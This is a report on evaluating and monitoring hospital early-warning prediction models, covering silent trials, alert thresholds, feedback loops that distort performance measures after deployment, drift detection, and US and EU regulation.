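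ICU transfers fell at Kaiser, did not rise significantly in New Jersey and rose by a quarter in the CONCERN trial. More transfers can be a good sign if patients reach the ICU earlier, but beds are limited. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of nearly 300,000 Kaiser stays in which moving patients early reduced deaths and shortened stays. Simulations in the same analysis showed that overly aggressive transfer fills the ICU, which is associated with worse outcomes. The paper's own calculations suggest that a hospital can avoid this by transferring only the patients with the very highest scores.

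Alerts can also prompt a decision not to treat aggressively. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a system on two British wards that sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135, while deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. At Kaiser, flagged patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral once the programme was running. Earlier palliative care may benefit dying patients in ways that death rates do not measure.

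### Why accuracy does not predict benefit

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain how an accurate model can save few lives. Two of the three also worked on the Kaiser study. Start with a model that scores each patient once, and suppose that the response to an alert cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion. Then:

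events prevented = (1 − ρ) × true alerts

ρ is the risk with the response divided by the risk without it. If the response halves the risk, ρ is 0.5 and 100 true alerts prevent 50 events. Under this assumption, catching more events always prevents more of them.

The assumption fails if some patients respond to treatment and others are too ill to save. Suppose 200 ward patients will die without treatment. Treatment would save half of one group of 100 and none of the other 100. Two models each flag 100 of the 200 and raise the same number of false alarms.

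| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatable patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Untreatable patients flagged | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths prevented | 40 | 10 |

The models have the same sensitivity and PPV, but Model A saves four times as many people. A hospital could not learn this from old records, because they don't show what would have happened if staff had responded to an alert. HAVEN's developers left deaths out of their label with this problem in mind.

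The timing of alerts has a similar effect. Schuler's group simulated patients as objects drifting along a line, with an event when an object crosses a mark. Treatment pushes the object back, but fails if it is already moving too fast. They tested one model with alert thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% risk. The share of alerts that were correct was 77% at the 20% threshold and 80% at the 40% threshold. The 40% threshold caught about half as many events as the 20% threshold, but in a simulated trial it prevented 74 events, compared with 606, because most of its alerts came too late. The 60% and 80% thresholds each prevented 27 or fewer.

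This also helps explain how an index with a mediocre AUROC could have helped in New Jersey. The alternative there was the hospitals' existing practice, not eCART, and under that practice three-quarters of high-risk stays had no rapid response call. An index that ranks patients less well than other models may still identify many whom a critical-care team can help. Alerts from a more accurate model may add nothing if staff are already treating the patients they flag.

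### Why a success may not transfer

The same mathematics shows why accuracy data matter. An alert cannot help a patient whom the model never flags, so responding to alerts can prevent at most the events that follow a first alert. A hospital can estimate that maximum from its own records before it turns the alerts on. When Schuler's group applied this method to Kaiser's model with an alert threshold of 4%, 61,753 stays had an alert and 8,351 of them went on to have an event. Even a perfect response would have prevented at most about 8,351 events, with staff responding to more than seven alerts for each one.

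False alarms also use up a rapid response team's limited time. If a team can make 20 visits a day, it reaches four deteriorating patients when the PPV is 20% and one when the PPV is 5%. The Epic index's PPV has varied by more than that between published tests, so a hospital that copies New Jersey's threshold of 60 and its phone alerts might send its team mostly to stable patients. A team using a model like the Criticality Index, which did no better than guessing in Washington, would visit patients more or less at random.

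The successful programmes all trained or checked their alerts locally, so they do not show what happens when a hospital skips this step. Kaiser trained its model on 649,418 of its own hospital stays. CONCERN's developers trained it in one of the trial's two health systems and validated it in the other. The New Jersey hospitals checked and adjusted their alerts before extending them across the system. These programmes' results are evidence for a tested model with a well-staffed response, so a hospital that buys only the model has little reason to expect the same benefit.

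A fall in deaths is also weak evidence that a model is accurate, because staff training or a new sepsis alert could reduce deaths with almost any model in place. Hospitals could separate the effect of the model from that of the response by randomizing which model triggers the same response, as Schuler's group suggests. If two models with different AUROCs then prevented the same number of deaths, the response would probably account for most of the benefit. Yin and colleagues found no randomized trial that directly compared predictive models with simple rules or continuous monitoring.

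## What should be checked before and after a model is switched on?

A hospital that wants results like Kaiser Permanente's first has to test whether the model works on its own patients, then keep checking it once the alerts are live. The later checks are harder because alerts that help patients also change the records analysts use to judge the model.

### Write the test down before running it

Before anyone sees a result, the hospital should decide what counts as an event, how soon after a prediction it must happen, and whether to count predictions, alerts or stays. Each choice can change a model's measured accuracy by more than the difference between competing models, so a team that chooses after seeing results can unintentionally pick a combination that makes the model look better than it is.

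How a hospital should test the model depends on who will get the alert. If alerts go to a rapid response nurse, whose job is to prevent emergencies, the hospital might count being put on a ventilator, needing drugs to raise blood pressure, cardiac arrest or unexpected death within 12 hours as an event. It might mute repeat alerts for six hours and count each remaining alert as one case. If the software will skip patients receiving comfort care, the test has to skip them too.

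The plan should also compare the model with NEWS2 on the same patients. Most hospitals already record the data used in NEWS2, so this takes little extra work, and a model that can't beat NEWS2 is hard to justify buying.

### Test on the hospital's own records

Analysts then run the unchanged model on a year or more of past admissions. They should report results for the whole hospital, for each type of unit, and for groups the model may serve badly, such as very old patients, cancer patients and people recovering from surgery. If the model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are inaccurate, the recalibration formula may be enough to correct them.

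The number of events limits how finely analysts can divide the results. For a sensitivity of s measured on n events, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n).

| Events in the group | Margin around a sensitivity of 50% |
|---|---|
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 25 | ±20 points |

A hospital with 400 events a year can measure a model's overall sensitivity well. If only 25 of those events occur on a surgical unit, they are too few to show whether the model catches a third or two-thirds of events there. The hospital can add more years of data or combine similar units. A clinician can also read the records of missed events, which may reveal a pattern that 25 cases can't establish statistically.

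### What a silent trial catches

Tests on past records can overstate how early a model would alert, because the archive may list data under a time before they were available. At noon on Tuesday, the nurse takes the vital signs of the woman with pneumonia but doesn't enter them until 13:10, with 12:00 as the time of measurement. In a test on past records, the model alerts at noon and gives eight hours' warning. On the ward, it could not have alerted before 13:10. Blood results can cause a bigger error. If the archive files a result under the time of the blood draw, the model may receive it hours before the laboratory finished the analysis.

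In a silent trial, the model scores live patients but staff can't see the scores. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this tests whether the required inputs arrive reliably, whether missing data and exclusions change in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical. It also catches faults such as one ward's monitors sending readings under a code the software doesn't recognize.

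The best-known case comes from medical imaging. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that detects kidney obstruction on ultrasound scans. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the first silent run. After the team fixed the problems they found, it reached 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. Without the silent run, a hospital using the original model would have given doctors scores no better than chance. A ward model uses different data and may fail in different ways.

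The silent run needs to last long enough to collect events. Duke University's health system checked a deterioration model on patients throughout 2024 before switching it on in May 2025, according to DIHI, its innovation institute. When Duke prepared to add a third hospital, Duke Regional, it began a separate check there instead of relying on results from the first. The software logged 119 notifications in five units between January and March 2026, and the team is comparing them with rapid response calls, cardiac arrests, ICU transfers and deaths. That is enough notifications to check the workload, but they give only a rough PPV. If 20% were correct, the margin of error would be at least 7 percentage points either way, and wider if several came from the same patient.

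According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers use the term "silent trial" inconsistently, report these trials in different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. A vendor's silent trial could therefore be a week of checking data feeds or a year of tracking patient outcomes. A buyer should ask how long it ran, how many events it included, and whether ward staff could see the scores.

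A silent trial can't show whether staff will respond to alerts, or whether responding helps. *AI as an intervention* makes this point by arguing that developers should judge a model as they would a treatment, by its effect on patients. On this view, a silent trial is a safe preliminary step that measures a proxy for that effect.

### Set the threshold from staff time

A hospital can also use a silent run to see how much work each threshold would create. In the invented results below, a hospital had two events a day over 90 days, and the software alerted at most once per stay. Each alert would take a nurse 20 minutes to handle.

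| Threshold | Alerts a day | PPV | Events flagged | Nurse time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 3.5% | 70% | 13 hours |
| Medium | 15 | 6.7% | 50% | 5 hours |
| High | 5 | 12% | 30% | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Even a hospital that cares most about missed patients may do better with the medium threshold than the low one. Suppose the rapid response nurses have six hours a day to spare, enough for 18 visits. With the low threshold, if they answer alerts in no particular order, they reach 18 of the 40 flagged patients and about 32% of the events. With the medium threshold, they reach every flagged patient and 50% of the events. The low threshold's extra alerts would leave more deteriorating patients unseen unless the nurses could sort the list and start with the highest scores.

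Duke similarly plans to set separate thresholds for Duke Regional, based on how the model performed there and how many patients the hospital's early intervention nurses can see.

Some adjustments can be made only after staff start using the system. At Duke University Hospital, nurses asked for a longer pause between notifications about the same patient, so the team lengthened it from four hours to six. The team also stopped notifications about patients on comfort care. By mid-April 2026, the system had sent 3,966 notifications for 1,437 hospital stays, an average of nearly three for each of those stays.

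### Agree when to stop

Before the first live alert, the hospital should write down what would make it switch the model off and who has the authority to do so. The criteria might include a data feed that fails for more than a few hours, two straight weeks of more alerts than the nurses can answer, or a PPV below an agreed minimum. Without such a list, the people who bought and championed the system will decide whether its performance is bad enough to switch it off. The hospital should also return the model to a silent run after a change of EHR version or a new release of the model.

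Hospitals have few documented examples to follow once a model is in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire them in practice.

### When a rescue looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model running silently at one hospital produces 500 alerts a month. An event follows 100 of them, and the model misses another 100 events. The hospital then switches the alerts on, and staff prevent 30 of the 100 events that the model predicted.

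| | Alerts hidden | Alerts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 500 |
| Alerts followed by an event | 100 | 70 |
| PPV | 20% | 14% |
| Events without an alert | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 41% |

The 30 patients rescued after an alert look like false alarms in the record, so the model's positive predictive value (PPV) appears to have fallen from 20% to 14%, even though the model has not changed. The measured PPV falls further as staff rescue more patients. If staff stopped responding to alerts, it would return to 20%, and a manager might mistake that for an improvement.

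The recorded PPV can also be too high. If the label is ICU transfer, an alert may lead a cautious doctor to move a stable patient, and the false alarm then counts as correct. With 20 such transfers a month, the recorded PPV would be 18%, and the hospital could easily conclude that little had changed. The same problem affects tests on past records from any hospital that already had alerts from NEWS2 or an older model.

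Retraining the model on records made after it was switched on does more damage than misreading them. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with similar vital signs would deteriorate without intervention. The model estimates their risk at 40%, staff respond, and only 16 deteriorate. A model retrained on those outcomes estimates the risk for such patients at 16%. If the alert threshold is 20%, it stops flagging them, staff stop responding, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate again.

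In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem and argued that developers updating a model have to account for the treatments it prompts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examined how such feedback loops between a model and its future training data can degrade the model.

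*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid and colleagues, 2023) simulated the use of predictive models with data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. A model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining on data that its own use had altered. When the simulated hospitals used models for death and kidney injury at the same time, each model altered the other's data and reduced its effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These were ICU models, and the size of the loss depended on how often the simulated doctors followed the alerts and how well treatment worked, which a real hospital rarely knows.

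### Measuring a model whose alerts are live

Hospitals have several ways around the problem, and each relies on an assumption that could fail.

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold some alerts at random | Staff treat patients with hidden alerts as they would have without the system | Some patients go without a useful alert |
| Weight patients by their chance of treatment | The record contains the reasons staff chose to treat | Analyst time, and reliable data on treatment |
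| Monitor inputs and alert rates | A harmful change will show up in the data or the scores | Little, but someone has to investigate each signal |
| Plot performance on a control chart | The expected level and its normal variation are known | Little, but it inherits any error in the outcomes |

Hiding one alert in ten at random gives the clearest evidence of what happens to patients without an alert, and comparing those patients with the rest shows how much the alerts help. In the example, the software would hide 50 alerts a month, about ten of them correct. The PPV calculated from the hidden alerts would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points after one month and about 3 after a year. Hiding them would also lead to roughly three events a month, or 36 a year, that staff would have prevented with an alert.

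Few hospitals would agree to randomly withhold alerts from some patients once they believed the alerts worked. Withholding is easier to defend at the start, when nobody knows whether they work, or for scores just above the threshold, where an alert probably does the least good. It also makes sense when nurses can't answer every alert, because chance already affects which ones go unanswered. Kollef's trial in St. Louis withheld alerts at random. However, nurses who work with alerts may get better at spotting deteriorating patients without them, so the comparison could understate the alerts' benefit.

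Propensity score weighting, the method used in the Danish comparison of NEWS with XGB-EWS, can be applied to patients who had an alert without hiding any alerts from staff. Suppose 500 patients are flagged. Staff treat 120 of the 150 who look plainly ill and 70 of the other 350, and 16 untreated patients in each group deteriorate. Counting only the untreated patients gives 32 of 310, or 10%, which would make the alerts look about half as accurate as they are. Weighting the untreated patients by their group's chance of treatment, so that they represent the whole group, brings the estimate back to 100 of 500, or 20%.

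The method would fail if staff treated all 150 of the sicker patients, because no untreated patients would be left to represent them. A hospital gets closer to that point as its staff respond better to alerts.

Monitoring inputs and alert rates is quick, and because it doesn't use outcomes, it isn't distorted when treatment changes them. If a ward normally has 35 alerts a week, chance alone will rarely take the number below 17. If the ward's breathing rates stopped reaching the software and alerts fell to 14, the team could know within a week, whereas a change in the PPV might take months to appear. But this method can miss a change in the risk associated with the same vital signs, for example when a new treatment halves it. It can also miss a shift towards patients with a characteristic that nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*,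 a study of imaging models, explains that a model may perform much worse in a subgroup and that hospitals often don't measure the characteristic that defines it.

Control charts come from factory quality control. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, argue that hospitals should use such tools to monitor models as they already do for other parts of care. The team plots a measure each month and draws limits around its expected value, usually three standard errors either side. For a PPV of 20% on 500 alerts:

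limits = 0.20 ± 3 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 500) = 14.6% to 25.4%

A stable process crosses these limits by chance about once every 370 months. CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations from month to month, detect a slow decline sooner.

Alerts that prevent the outcomes they predict can make a working model look faulty on a PPV chart. Here, the 30 rescues lower the PPV to 14%, below the lower limit, so the chart would signal a fault in the first month. Plotting only the withheld alerts removes that error, but with 50 of them a month the limits widen to 3% and 37%, and the chart would detect only a very large drop in PPV. A sensible approach is to chart inputs and alert counts every week and check the PPV using withheld alerts collected over a year or more.

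### Detecting harmful shifts in Toronto

The fullest test of monitoring a model without outcome data comes from seven Toronto hospitals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 general medicine patients. They trained a neural network on admissions from 2010 to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use on patients from 2019 and 2020. The model predicted death rather than ICU transfer, but its patients were ward patients and its inputs included many of the blood tests that ward models use.

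One detector compares the model's predictions for a reference group with its predictions for recent patients. A statistical test then estimates whether both sets of predictions could have come from the same population. This can reveal a change before the recent patients' outcomes are known.

The detector found shifts when patients were younger than the reference group, or when they came from nursing homes or other acute care institutions. A model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic hospitals. The detector also found shifts when doctors at one hospital changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) they ordered. Neither change means that patients were sicker, yet after both, the model's AUROC for patients with lung disease was 0.12 lower. After the change in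 BNP testing, it was 0.26 lower for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

The time window also affected whether the researchers found a shift. They found none when they compared the whole pandemic period with the years before it, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown, when they used a rolling 14-day window.

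Using the detector to decide when to update the model worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays for a shift in the data and retrained on the most recent 60 days. Training for longer made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. During the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of a model that was never updated.

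That figure is hard to believe. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, close to guessing, after scoring between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups the researchers reported. They also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same period they used to measure the gain, which inflates the result. The finding that updating helped is more credible than the size of the gain. Nobody on the wards saw this model's predictions, so the study also doesn't show what would happen if alerts had prevented some events during the period the recent data cover.

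### Updating without losing ground

Retraining is the most drastic kind of update and is often unnecessary. If a data feed has broken, the hospital should repair it, and if only the event rate has changed, recalibration may be enough. A hospital that retrains should treat the result as a new model, test it on patients more recent than its training data, run it silently beside the old one, and keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. If staff were already receiving alerts when the training data were collected, the data should include the treatments that followed those alerts or come from patients whose alerts were withheld.

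*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* sorts this work into preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive approaches, from building a model whose performance declines slowly to repairing one after a problem occurs. It recommends combining all four because each has different weaknesses. A detector like Toronto's is a responsive measure and depends on someone choosing what to monitor, so a nurse who reports that the alerts no longer make sense may notice a problem it misses.

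### How many US hospitals check

In 2024, the year covered by the latest federal survey, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models within their EHR (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). About nine in ten of those hospitals used them to predict how inpatients' conditions would develop or what risks they faced. The table covers the hospitals with such models.

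| What they checked | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after going live | 79% | 58% |

Few hospitals said they had done no checks, but 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored them after they went live. This is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

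The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested the models' accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% tested them locally for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

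These figures probably overstate how well early-warning models are checked. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey, the models include tools for billing and scheduling, and hospitals could count anything from a quick look at a dashboard to a year-long silent trial as an evaluation. In 2026, 93% of health systems were deploying AI of some kind, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it, according to Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*.

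### The FDA and early-warning software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support software from that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To be excluded, software must, among other things, inform a clinician's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.

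The previous version, from 2022, also ruled out software for time-critical decisions, which would cover most ward alerts. The 2026 version drops that item from the list, but at least one passage still says that such software fails the test, according to National Law Review, which suggests the agency may have left the passage in by mistake. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by contrast, says it is wrong to conclude that these tools are now exempt, and points to several examples in the new guidance that still treat them as devices. On that reading, a model whose alerts call a nurse to the bedside within minutes is still a device.

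Some makers have gone through FDA review. The agency cleared eCARTv5 on June 21, 2024. The clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces also name two earlier products, CLEWICU and the software that calculates the Rothman Index. The Epic Deterioration Index is one of the most widely studied scores but appears to have no FDA clearance.

The FDA cleared eCARTv5 without requiring its maker, AgileMD, to show that patients did better. AgileMD submitted accuracy results and a test of how well staff could use the software, and the FDA found eCARTv5 "substantially equivalent" to CLEWICU, which predicts respiratory failure and unstable circulation in patients already in intensive care. After clearance, the company must report adverse events linked to the device and follow the FDA's quality rules, and some changes to the software need a new submission. Makers can also file a plan for future changes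 in advance, which can cover retraining.

### Transparency rules for record vendors

In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive models got them from their EHR vendor, so federal rules for those vendors matter as much as the FDA's. Since January 2025, vendors with federal certification have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who built and paid for it, which patients it suits, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. They have also had to apply risk management to these tools.

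Both duties end on December 28, 2026, under HTI-5, a rule from ONC, the federal health IT office. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed dropping 34 of the 60 certification criteria and the "model cards" that contain the 31 facts. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule dropped only 14 criteria but still removed the model cards.

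The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most of the public comments opposed the change. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts the first point but argues that the cards were mainly read by the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Nonalgorithmic is right that a purchasing committee has time to read 31 facts and a night nurse does not. From late December, the committee will have to ask for those facts in the contract and again with each new version.

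### Guidance from the Joint Commission and the EU AI Act

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on AI in September 2025. They advise hospitals to set up a governance structure, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality after deployment and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary.

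The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further, but its requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. Software that guides treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the Act classes such AI as high-risk. Its makers will have to manage risks, document their training data and keep monitoring the product after sale. If the model keeps learning in use, they will also have to reduce the risk that its outputs bias its later inputs. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, follow the maker's instructions and report serious incidents. The Act set a start date of August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028.

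### What none of the rules requires

Neither the American rules nor the European Act requires a hospital to test a model on its own past patients before using it, run a silent trial, compare the model with NEWS2, or have any way of separating rescues from false alarms. Neither sets a minimum sensitivity or PPV, or requires a hospital to publish its results. A US hospital could probably switch on an uncleared model that ranks its patients no better than chance without breaking any rule that applies to the hospital itself, as long as the model did not discriminate.
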